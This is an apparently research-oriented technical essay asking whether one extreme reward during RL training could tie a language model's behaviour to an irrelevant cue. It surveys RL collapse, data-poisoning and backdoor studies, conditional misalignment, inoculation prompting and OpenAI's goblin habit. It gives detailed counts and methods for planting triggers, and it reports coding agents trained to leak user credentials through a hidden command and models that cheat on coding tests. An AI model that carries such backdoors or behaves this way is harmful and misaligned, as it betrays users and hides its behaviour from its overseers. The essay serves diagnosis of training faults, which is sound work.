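However, removing the most extreme penalties does not reliably help. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), stricter clipping of unlikely penalized tokens suppressed the outlying updates, but the run still collapsed. Penalties on unlikely tokens normally make a model's choices more concentrated, and restricting them let the choices become too random. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) identifies ordinary gradient noise as another cause of instability. It reports that reducing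 this noise stabilized training better than two methods designed to correct mismatches between the programs used for generation and training.

Even very small penalties can precede collapse if they continue for long enough. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested penalties on the length of a model's reasoning. A penalty one thirtieth as strong as the reward for a correct answer led to collapse by step 800, and every larger penalty also led to collapse at some point. One run without a length penalty collapsed too, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

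### Telling lost ability from a learned association

A collapsed model may fail on YAML tasks because it fails on everything, so here too a tester needs to compare YAML with another format, such as JSON. Suppose success on YAML tasks falls from 80% to 50% after the bug. If success on similar JSON tasks falls from 80% to 52%, only two percentage points of the YAML drop are specific to YAML. If success on the JSON tasks falls only to 79%, 29 points are specific to YAML, which would be a reason to look for an aversion.

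Large changes in behaviour can fail to show up in overall scores. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a coding agent whose validation score rose from 29.7% to 33.3% while its average number of turns per task more than doubled. Over the same period, the number of degenerate attempts, such as those that ran past 60 turns without success, rose from 23 to 194. An aversion to one file format is a much narrower change, so it could easily go undetected in an overall score.

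The features most clearly involved in collapse appear constantly. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) examines failed runs in which most of the tokens that reached the clipping limits were formatting symbols such as angle brackets. Once the agent stopped writing these correctly, its tool calls failed and training collapsed. This is almost the opposite of the Alice case, where the name is rare and appears only in the prompt.

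*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) is the closest report of a collapse tied to context. As training proceeded, a 1.5-billion-parameter model became too likely to write certain control tokens that structure a tool call, and it combined them wrongly. Under particular prompt formats, it then ended its attempts in a malformed way. A prompt format could serve as a cue, but this problem developed over repeated training and affected tokens that were part of the task. Training the model on worked examples of tool use beforehand made the later reinforcement learning stable. This suggests that the model collapsed because it had not learned the structure of tool calls well enough, rather than because one episode had made it respond badly to a format.

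## Judging from backdoors how many examples tie behaviour to a cue

Backdoor researchers deliberately train the kind of association that an extreme episode might create by accident. They pick a cue irrelevant to the task, train a model to behave differently whenever the cue is present, and count how many training examples this takes. They also test the cue in unseen inputs, so they measure more than recall of the training examples.

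*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports attacks on models that learn to match images with captions. Three false captions among 3 million examples made the model misclassify one particular image in 40% of trials. Making a small visual patch change the classification of any image took about 300 examples for a 50% success rate. A cue that worked across images therefore took about a hundred times as many examples as a mistake about one image. Training went through the data 30 times, so even the three false captions came up 90 times in total.

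### When one example is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single example can create a backdoor under certain conditions. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Training minimizes

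$$\tfrac12 \lVert f\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\, f\cdot x_i)$$

Here f is the list of weights, x is an input and y is its class, +1 or −1. The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalizes each example whose score is not on the correct side by a margin of at least 1, and C sets how much the examples count.

Suppose one example of class +1 consists only of a cue that no other example contains, such as a column of the data that is otherwise always zero. If the cue has strength r and weight w, the other examples have no influence on w, and training simply minimizes

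$$\tfrac12 w^2 + C\max(0,\; 1 - w r)$$

If r is larger than 1/√C, the minimum is at w = 1/r, which gives the example a score of exactly 1. The model has then fully learned the example, however many others there are. Adding a strong enough version of the cue to any other input moves that input into class +1, while predictions for inputs without the cue don't change. Peinemann and colleagues confirmed this by adding an unused column to real data.

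The weight on Alice's name in the three-weight model also survived because no later episode used it. However, the theorem requires the example to stay in the dataset throughout training. If the example were removed after one update, the term that keeps weights small would gradually return w to zero, though this could take very long in a language model. With a learning rate of 0.000003 and a weight-decay setting of 0.1, an otherwise untouched weight would shrink by only about 0.3% over 10,000 updates.

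If ordinary data use the cue's direction even slightly, a single example has to be much stronger. The theorem then requires

$$r > \tfrac12\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

where n is the number of ordinary examples, R is the greatest length of any ordinary input and τ is the highest cosine similarity between the cue and an ordinary input. With 1,000 examples and R and C both equal to 1, an unused cue needs a strength of just over 1. If τ is 0.1, it needs a strength of about 100. This is a worst-case figure, and on three of the seven datasets that Peinemann and colleagues tested, the successful example was no larger than ordinary ones.

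A reward of −100 changes how heavily an episode counts, but not how strong the cue is. If an example counts 100 times as heavily, 100C replaces C in the formula for w, and an unused cue needs only a tenth of the strength. So an extreme reward could let the model pick up a fainter cue, provided nothing else in the training data uses it.

Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs. The proof assumes very wide layers without constant terms, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and training in infinitely small steps. In their experiments, networks with three or five hidden layers learned the single example, and the cue then worked on all the test data. These networks went through their training data 10 or 15 times, so the single example again contributed to more than one update.

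Language models do not fit the theorem's conditions well. The formula in the proof gives two perpendicular inputs a cosine similarity of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. A cue that is unique in the input can therefore overlap considerably with other data deeper in the network. Tomihari's measurements in language models are consistent with this. The closest match to an unused direction is the row of the input embedding table for a name that occurs only once.

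### Counts in language models

Experiments on language models have needed far more than one example to tie a behaviour to a cue. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

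The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet they needed no more of these documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Text without the trigger evidently does little to stop the model from learning the association, much as the theorem would predict for a cue that hardly appears in other data.

Fine-tuning took fewer examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 examples to learn to switch from English to German after a trigger with a success rate above 80%, and that number hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues that came closer to an aversion, in which 100 examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

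Larger steps can replace some of the examples. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, where each example had its own update, multiplying the learning rate by 16 cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20. Six would have been enough if step size and number of examples were fully interchangeable. Raising the learning rate is also not quite comparable to giving one extreme reward, because it enlarges the steps from ordinary examples too.

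The closest evidence on the effect of a handful of updates comes from Pythia-6.9B. Souly and colleagues continued its training with batches of 1,024 texts, all containing the trigger, and four such updates produced a high success rate. If their fitted curve for this model counts batches, it gives a success rate of about 14% after one update and 90% after four.

A grader bug could easily affect four updates, but these four used 4,096 texts. The texts varied in everything except the trigger and the switch to German, so adding their gradients strengthened the link between those two far more than anything else. If one episode's gradient were 1,024 times as long instead, it would strengthen the links to every accidental detail of that episode along with the link to Alice. This is the main reason to doubt that a huge reward can have the same effect as many examples.

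When Souly and colleagues packed more triggered texts into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on such texts, though they haven't tested this explanation directly. If they are right, a single episode is less likely to tie behaviour to a cue, however large the episode is.

Even a well-learned backdoor can fade during training that never includes its trigger. After Llama-3.1-8B had learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary examples without the trigger brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In a real network, training on ordinary examples changes weights that the backdoor also uses. The Pythia backdoor faded more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of ordinary updates. It also became narrower.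 At first, a phrase resembling the trigger sometimes caused the switch to German, but it rarely did after a little more ordinary training.

### An ordinary cue in a coding agent

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used a cue much more like a customer's name or a file format. They trained coding agents to leak the user's credentials through a hidden command whenever the date in the system prompt fell in 2026. In 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the numbers of triggered and ordinary conversations separately. They counted the backdoor as learned if the agent ran the command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

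No run with fewer than 750 triggered conversations met that standard, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 triggered conversations. Their share of the data predicted success poorly. When it was between 25% and 35%, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but only 6 of 17 did when it was between 35% and 45%.

| Study | What the cue changed | Examples | Passes over the data |
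|---|---|---|---|
| Peinemann and colleagues | Class of any input, in small networks | 1 | 10 or 15 |
| Carlini and Terzis | Class of any image | About 300, for 50% success | 30 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Normal text to gibberish | 250 (100 failed) | 1 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | English to German | 50 to 90 | 1 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Added a hidden command | About 1,000 (none below 750) | 2 |

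It isn't clear why the coding agent needed so many more examples than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The date is less conspicuous than a strange phrase, and running an extra command is a different kind of behaviour from changing language, but the models and training settings also differed.

Chance also had a large effect. Four runs used the same 2,000 triggered and 2,386 ordinary conversations and differed only in their random seed. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, but the agents ran the hidden command on 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests. Someone repeating a training run to see whether a bug causes an aversion would therefore need several seeds, and couldn't use the loss to choose which runs to examine.

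The number of ordinary conversations determined whether the behaviour stayed tied to the date. In successful runs with at least as many ordinary conversations as triggered ones, 31 of 36 agents ran the command on at most 2% of ordinary requests. In successful runs with more triggered conversations than ordinary ones, only 7 of 27 agents were that selective. With just 795 ordinary conversations, the median agent ran the command on 94% of ordinary requests, so it had learned the behaviour without tying it to the date.

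The Alice episode has no matching version without Alice, because all eight attempts in its group answer the same prompt. Successful edits for other customers provide some contrast, but those tasks differ in many other ways. The lack of a close comparison is another reason to expect a general reluctance to edit rather than one specific to Alice.

Sampling at a very high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, distinguished the backdoored agents from ordinary ones when standard safety benchmarks did not. At a temperature of 2, the backdoored agents ran the hidden command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while agents trained without triggered conversations never ran it in 12,000 trials across the two highest temperatures. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew which command to look for. An aversion to YAML would give no such clear sign, since agents sometimes avoid a format for good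 reasons.

### Whether a larger reward replaces more examples

The language-model experiments above used supervised training, in which no example carries an extreme weight. Studies of poisoned rewards in reinforcement learning vary both the size of the reward and the number of affected steps, but in small agents trained on games and simulators.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) added a cue to a small share of an agent's observations. When the cue was present, the agent received a reward of +c for a chosen action and −c for any other. On a simulated highway-merging task, an earlier method made the agent take the chosen action 57% of the time when c was 40 and the cue appeared in 0.5% of steps. Increasing the share to 2.5% raised this above 90%. A newer method reached nearly 100% with c at only 20 and the cue in 0.5% of steps. It picked the steps at random, but it waited until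 the episode had finished to alter them, and it also changed the reward on the step before each one to offset the effect of the new reward. The way a method altered the rewards therefore mattered at least as much as their size.

Rathbun and colleagues also prove that rewards of a fixed size c can fail however large c is. In their counterexample, the return from a competing action grows with c, so no value of c makes the chosen action the best one.

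Rewards that are too small can fail as well. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), kept all rewards within each task's normal range. Under this limit, the earlier method succeeded only 1.2% of the time on the highway task, even with the cue in 10% of steps. Twenty times as many examples did not make up for the smaller rewards. The comparison is imperfect, because the set-ups were not identical and normal rewards on this task are always positive, which ruled out any penalty. A new method stayed within the normal range and reached 100% success on five of seven tasks by making the cue coincide with good outcomes. A strong association therefore does not require an extreme reward.

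Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related problem in theory, where an attacker changes rewards to force a whole pattern of behaviour. The attack can't work if the changes stay below a certain size, but it can above a second, higher threshold. If the attacker adapts to what the agent has learned, the number of steps needed grows polynomially with the number of situations in the task. It grows exponentially if the attacker, like a grader bug, doesn't adapt.

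These results suggest that a reward has to be large enough to change which action has the highest return, and that once it is, repetition and consistency matter more than making it larger. None of the experiments poisoned only one episode.

As an upper estimate, the Alice attempt without normalization would count as about 177 ordinary examples if giving one example more weight had the same effect as adding more examples. That is more than GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn the switch to German, but fewer than the 250 documents or 750 conversations in the other experiments. After division by the group's standard deviation, the attempt would count as fewer than three. The learning-rate results suggest that the true numbers are lower, and Adam further limits the size of the step.

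### What attackers do that accidents don't

Attackers choose cues that stand out. In several of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a phrase of three Latin-sounding words that would almost never appear in ordinary text. YAML files, by contrast, appear throughout a coding run. The date in SilentCall was less conspicuous, but each triggered conversation had an ordinary counterpart with a different year, which singled out the date as the relevant feature.

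Attackers also make every example pair the cue with the same behaviour, whereas seven of the eight attempts in the Alice group earn a good reward. The association in Yang and colleagues' tool-use experiment depended on consistent pairing too. A backdoor example usually shows the model exactly what to do, while a penalty only discourages what it did. An accidental association would therefore probably need more examples than a deliberate backdoor to produce equally reliable behaviour.

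A weaker behaviour might need fewer examples. These studies look for success rates of 50% to 100%, so an agent that declined 5% more of Alice's requests than Maria's would count as a failed backdoor, though it could still be a serious fault for a developer. The counts make it very unlikely that one episode would produce a strong, dependable aversion, but they are much weaker evidence against a slight bias.

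They also assume that the bug occurs only once. A grader that fails on every YAML file would penalize hundreds of different episodes that share this feature, and those episodes would resemble an attacker's training data much more closely than a single episode with a reward of −100 does.

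## Telling one extreme episode from many small rewards

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers about unrelated subjects, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward fault that recurred over many episodes. Anyone who suspects that one bad episode caused an odd behaviour has to rule out this kind of slow, repeated cause first.

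### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was too familiar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

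Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, this time mostly under one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, called "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

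OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored those with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A reward with no preference would have favoured them in about half.

The creature words were irrelevant to what the developers wanted, but they raised the reward, so they are not strictly incidental features. The case is closer to the Alice question in how the habit spread. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion during training.

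Suppose the word's rate under Nerdy rose from 1% to 10%. The word was 78 times rarer in other responses, so a proportional rise there would be from about 0.013% to 0.13%. Both rises are tenfold, so they are equal changes in log-probability. By the influence formula, the changes would be equal if the updates worked mainly through weights that both contexts use. Equal changes also fit Tomihari's proof that part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token's probability in every context. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

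Later training amplified the habit. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and many of the examples prepared for GPT-5.5 contained goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses.

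Reuse of this kind can also preserve a habit that is no longer rewarded. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through ten generations of models, each trained on numbers that passed the trait on from the previous one. The trait appeared in 56% of responses in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, compared with none in the original model. Filtering doesn't always stop such inheritance. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied Gemini models' tendency to get confused about dates. Having a different model write the training responses for a small set of prompts removed the confusion, but dropping those prompts from training did not.

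### What a single episode would have left behind

A reward preference can be too weak to notice in any one episode and still dominate a run. Suppose mentioning a goblin raises an episode's advantage by 0.05 on average, while chance moves it up or down by 0.5. Over 100 episodes, the preference adds up to 5, which is about the same size as the typical net effect of chance. Over 10,000 episodes, the preference adds up to 500, while the typical net effect of chance is only about 50.

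Without normalization, the Alice attempt's advantage equals 1,768 of these nudges combined. But as with the triggered texts in the Pythia experiment, only training on the separate episodes would single out the one feature they share.

If a single oversized reward had caused the goblin mentions, at most one of the audited datasets would have contained the episode, and the others would have shown no consistent preference. Mentions would probably have jumped at one update and then levelled off or faded. OpenAI instead describes a habit that "crept in subtly", without a spike in any training metric. One episode with a goblin in it would also be unlikely to produce mentions of raccoons, ogres and pigeons, whereas a reward for creature metaphors explains all of them.

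The habit's return in successive models is weaker evidence. OpenAI reused model outputs, so a habit with a single origin could in principle also have spread through those outputs, as the owl trait did.

OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the faulty reward, so its account rests on patterns in the data. It also doesn't say how large the extra reward was. It attributes the goblins to one of many small incentives, but also calls the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high". The evidence that the reward was repeated comes from the audit, which found the preference across most of the datasets.

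### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

The goblin habit was easy to find because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Other habits appear only when a prompt resembles the training data, which makes them more like an aversion triggered only by Alice or YAML.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied models that had learned bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For GPT-4o, the share of such answers rises from 20% to 65% when the questions evoke a coding context.

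Mixing good examples into the training data hid the bad behavior without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 good conversations reduced the rate with this prompt to 0.41%, which was still ten times the rate without the prompt.

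In another experiment, the cue was a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of them for fish. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were harmless. The trained model always answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were bad. Nobody had intended fishing trips to be a trigger. The model had learned from many poisonous fish recipes and many harmless recipes without fish.

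Inoculation prompting is meant to keep unwanted behaviour from spreading. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, so that training is less likely to change how the model behaves in general. They leave the instruction out at deployment. The technique often works, but the instruction can become a cue for the unwanted behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Training went through the data seven times, so the 90 questions came up 630 times. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses when a prompt used the same answer format as those questions. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt at test time, four of the ten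 never called themselves Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of responses. With the training prompt at test time, the rate was close to 100%.

Other prompts also triggered the persona, including the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so in 90% of responses, though the models differed only in their random seed. So even a tester who knows the training data may fail to guess which prompts will trigger a behaviour.

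All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own responses, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the inoculation prompt triggered bad answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's responses. Prompts that only resembled that prompt no longer had any effect. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way, so this protection depends on the model.

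### An invented word and an irrelevant format

An ordinary instruction may become a cue partly because its words already mean something. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this with an invented token. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode that the token names. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice, with the token in every system prompt.

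Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice on 21% of test questions, compared with 49% for a model that had not read the documents. But the separation was easy to undo, even without the token. Telling the model it was in "simulation mode" raised the rate to 43%, and "quarantine mode" raised it to 51%. The same phrases had produced no dangerous advice before the model was fine-tuned on such advice, so the fine-tuning had created the link between the phrases and the behavior.

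O'Brien and colleagues also ran an experiment with GRPO that bears more directly on the Alice question. Each prompt combined a request for advice with unrelated requirements, such as avoiding exclamation marks. Half of the reward depended on how dangerous the advice was and half on meeting the requirements. The requirements became a cue for dangerous advice, and after training the models gave more bad answers to new questions when similar requirements followed the question.

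This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can tie a behaviour to an irrelevant part of the prompt. However, the format requirements appeared in every training episode, and they hardly affected models trained with an inoculation prompt that openly asked for dangerous advice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a prompt leaves little for the format to explain, though they haven't tested this.

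### When a habit stays with its context

The goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but the poison stayed mostly with fish. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict whether a trained behaviour will spread. They argue that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when it has no special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should therefore change the default too, so the new behaviour spreads. Training under a prompt that evokes a very different persona should mostly affect that persona.

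To measure this, they trained models under one system prompt and tested them under many. If B(s) is how often the trained model shows the behaviour under prompt s, the narrowness of what it learned under the training prompt s₀ is

$$\Delta(s_0) = B(s_0) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

where S is the set of other test prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour. For example, they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then did so in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. A habit that appeared equally often everywhere would have a narrowness of zero.

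Before training, the researchers measured the distance between personas. For each system prompt, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts and averaged its internal activations at the last input token. They then calculated the cosine distance between this average and the average with no added system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. Learning tended to be narrower at greater distances from the default, with an average correlation across the four behaviours of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and about a third for Llama, which makes it a useful but imperfect guide.

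Changing the distance also changed how far a habit spread. One model was first trained to respond under a playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. When it later learned to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, the cheating spread completely, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. Earlier training on a different behaviour could have a similar effect. Teaching a model to mention goblins with no system prompt reduced the narrowness of flattery it later learned under other prompts from 20.7 to 7.4 points. How far a habit spreads after a grader bug may therefore depend on what the model learned earlier in the run.

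One of their results seems to conflict with OpenAI's, but the two use different measures. A goblin habit learned under the playful-mentor prompt, which was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, stayed narrow without any preparation, at 61.9 points. Narrowness is a difference in percentage points, while OpenAI compared relative increases. In the earlier example, where mentions rose tenfold both with and without the Nerdy prompt, narrowness would still be almost 10 points, close to the maximum for a habit with a rate of 10%. A habit can therefore stay concentrated in its original context while growing by the same proportion elsewhere.

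The experiments most similar to the case where the irrelevant context is a customer's name used arbitrary system prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, always with the same trigger in the system prompt, and then asked it general questions outside finance.

| Trigger in the system prompt | Bad answers with the trigger | Bad answers without it |
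|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| An unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% |

The session number appeared in all 6,000 examples, yet the model misbehaved almost as often without it. The training data contained no examples of good behaviour under other session numbers, so nothing taught the model that the number mattered. The fish recipes had such contrasts, and questions without tags provided them in the tool-use experiment of Yang and colleagues.

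A name is about as arbitrary as a session number, so a lasting reluctance to edit files for Alice would probably extend to Maria too. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, because Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts and not names or files inside a task. Their 120 models also learned by supervised fine-tuning. In a separate GRPO run, though, a model that learned to cheat under a programmer prompt did so in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and 53.6% under one that forbade cheating. (They propose a training penalty to limit this spread, called persona-preserving regularization.)

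### When training selects a habit that already exists

A cue can also affect behaviour quickly if the model already has a habit tied to it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such a model by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two named characters. The first character answered correctly when the question carried tag A and refused when it carried tag B, and the second did the reverse. The questions under the two tags were identical, and the model adopted each character about half the time.

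They then used reinforcement learning on 480 questions with tag A only, rewarding correct answers. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with tag A and fell from 40% to zero with tag B. Training on tag B had the opposite effect. An earlier version of the study, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, describes the same result. Training on tag A had made the model almost always adopt the first character, who refused tag B questions, although the model retained the ability to answer them.

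Barzdukas and colleagues analyse this as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has share wᵢ of the model's responses and earns an average reward rᵢ. If the shares come from scores ηᵢ through the usual softmax formula, the training pressure on each score is

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the average reward over all policies. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If two policies are equally good and the best available, the one with the larger share grows faster, because wᵢ multiplies its pressure.

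Suppose half of a coding agent's responses fail and earn 0, while 30% edit the YAML file and 20% convert it to JSON first, and both approaches earn 1. When failures have fallen to 1%, the equation gives about 82% for editing and 17% for converting. Editing has gone from 1.5 times as common as converting to nearly five times as common, even though both earn the same reward.

This suggests that an extreme episode could have a lasting effect by causing a small initial change. If the penalty made editing slightly less common than converting, ordinary rewards could then widen the gap and leave the model with a habit of converting YAML files. Nobody has tested this with a single episode. The equation assumes policies that never change and an exact average over all possible responses, whereas noise in a real run could reverse a small difference. The refusals in the experiment also came from 1,500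 deliberate training examples, which an ordinary model would not have seen.

### Signs that separate the two causes

A tester who finds that a model has an aversion to YAML after a grader bug can look for four differences between a single cause and a repeated one.

| Sign | One extreme episode | Many small rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The aversion appears soon after the episode, then levels off or fades | It keeps growing while the rewards continue |
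| Dose | Leaving out that episode prevents it | Leaving out any one episode changes little |
| Recurrence of the cue | Other episodes with YAML show no unusual pattern of rewards | Avoiding YAML earns slightly more across many tasks |
| Variation across seeds | Reruns without the episode don't develop it | Many reruns develop it, to varying degrees |

To check the timing, the tester needs saved copies of the model from just before and just after the episode. With Adam's usual β₁ of 0.9, an isolated gradient spike produces about nine tenths of its effect on a weight within 22 updates. A change that begins 500 updates later is unlikely to be a direct effect of the episode, though the episode could still have caused a small shift that later training amplified.

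A sudden rise can also come from steady rewards. If a habit starts at 0.1% of responses and each update raises its log-odds by 0.01, it takes about 230 updates to reach 1% and another 460 to reach 50%. On a chart of percentages, the habit seems to appear suddenly. The rise can look even more abrupt in a real run, because the algorithm can reward a habit only when the model shows it. Plotting the log-odds makes a steady cause easier to recognize. In the GRPO experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, misbehaviour began at widely different times across seeds, so timing from one run is weak evidence unless the change coincides with the suspect update.

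Changing the size of the penalty or the number of examples is a less informative test than it seems. Under standard GRPO, a smaller penalty would leave the Alice group's advantages the same, so the aversion would not shrink even if the episode had caused it. When Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code from 20% to 90%, bad answers with the Python prompt rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%, and on some individual questions they became less common. A weak response to the number of examples therefore doesn't rule out many small rewards as the cause.

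To check for recurrence, a tester can copy OpenAI's audit and compare the rewards of attempts at the same task with and without a certain word in the response. All the attempts in a group share the same prompt, so to test a name or file in the prompt, the tester has to compare actions instead. For example, they can check whether converting a YAML file gets a higher advantage than editing it, and whether the same is true for JSON. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

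Rerunning training without the extreme episode gives the most direct comparison, but a few reruns may not be enough to identify the cause. If repeated rewards produce the aversion in 60% of seeds, there is about a 6% chance that none of three reruns will show it. If they produce it in 30% of seeds, the chance rises to 34%, and the tester could easily blame the episode for an aversion that the ordinary rewards had caused.

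## Deciding how far fear conditioning is a guide

Some animals learn a lasting fear from one bad event. Radulovic, Kammermeier and Spiess (1998), in *Generalization of fear responses in C57BL/6N mice*, gave mice a single electric shock in a chamber. When the mice returned to it, they froze and moved little, and they reacted about as strongly in a second, new chamber. The fear developed only if the mice experienced the chamber before the shock, so it depended on associating the chamber with the shock and not only on the pain.

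Whether to expect the same of a language model after the −100 episode depends on which parts of animal learning have a counterpart in a training run.

### A learning rule with the form of a gradient step

In Pavlovian conditioning, a neutral stimulus such as a tone comes before an important event such as food or a shock, and the animal begins to respond to the tone itself. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, describe the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 as the most influential theory of how this happens. On each trial, the strength V of cue i changes by

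$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,(\lambda - V_T)$$

Here λ is the greatest strength the shock can support, which is higher for a stronger shock. V_T is the combined strength of all the cues present, and the difference λ − V_T measures how surprising the shock is. The value of α depends on the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, and β depends on the shock.

The rule is a form of gradient descent. Suppose an animal predicts the shock by adding up the strengths of the cues, and its squared error is

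$$E = \tfrac12\,(\lambda - V_T)^2$$

The negative derivative of E with respect to any one V is λ − V_T, so the Rescorla–Wagner rule performs gradient descent on E with step size αβ. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, notes that the rule is a form of least mean squares, a standard method for fitting predictions to data.

On the first trial, every strength is zero, so each cue gains αβλ, the same amount it would gain if it were the only cue present. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a tone with salience α = 0.4 gains 0.20 and a light with α = 0.2 gains 0.10. The cues begin to compete only on the second trial, when their combined strength reduces the surprise to 0.70. The tone then gains 0.14, compared with 0.16 if it had been the only cue from the start. The rule therefore associates a single event with every cue present, as the three-weight model of the Alice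 episode does.

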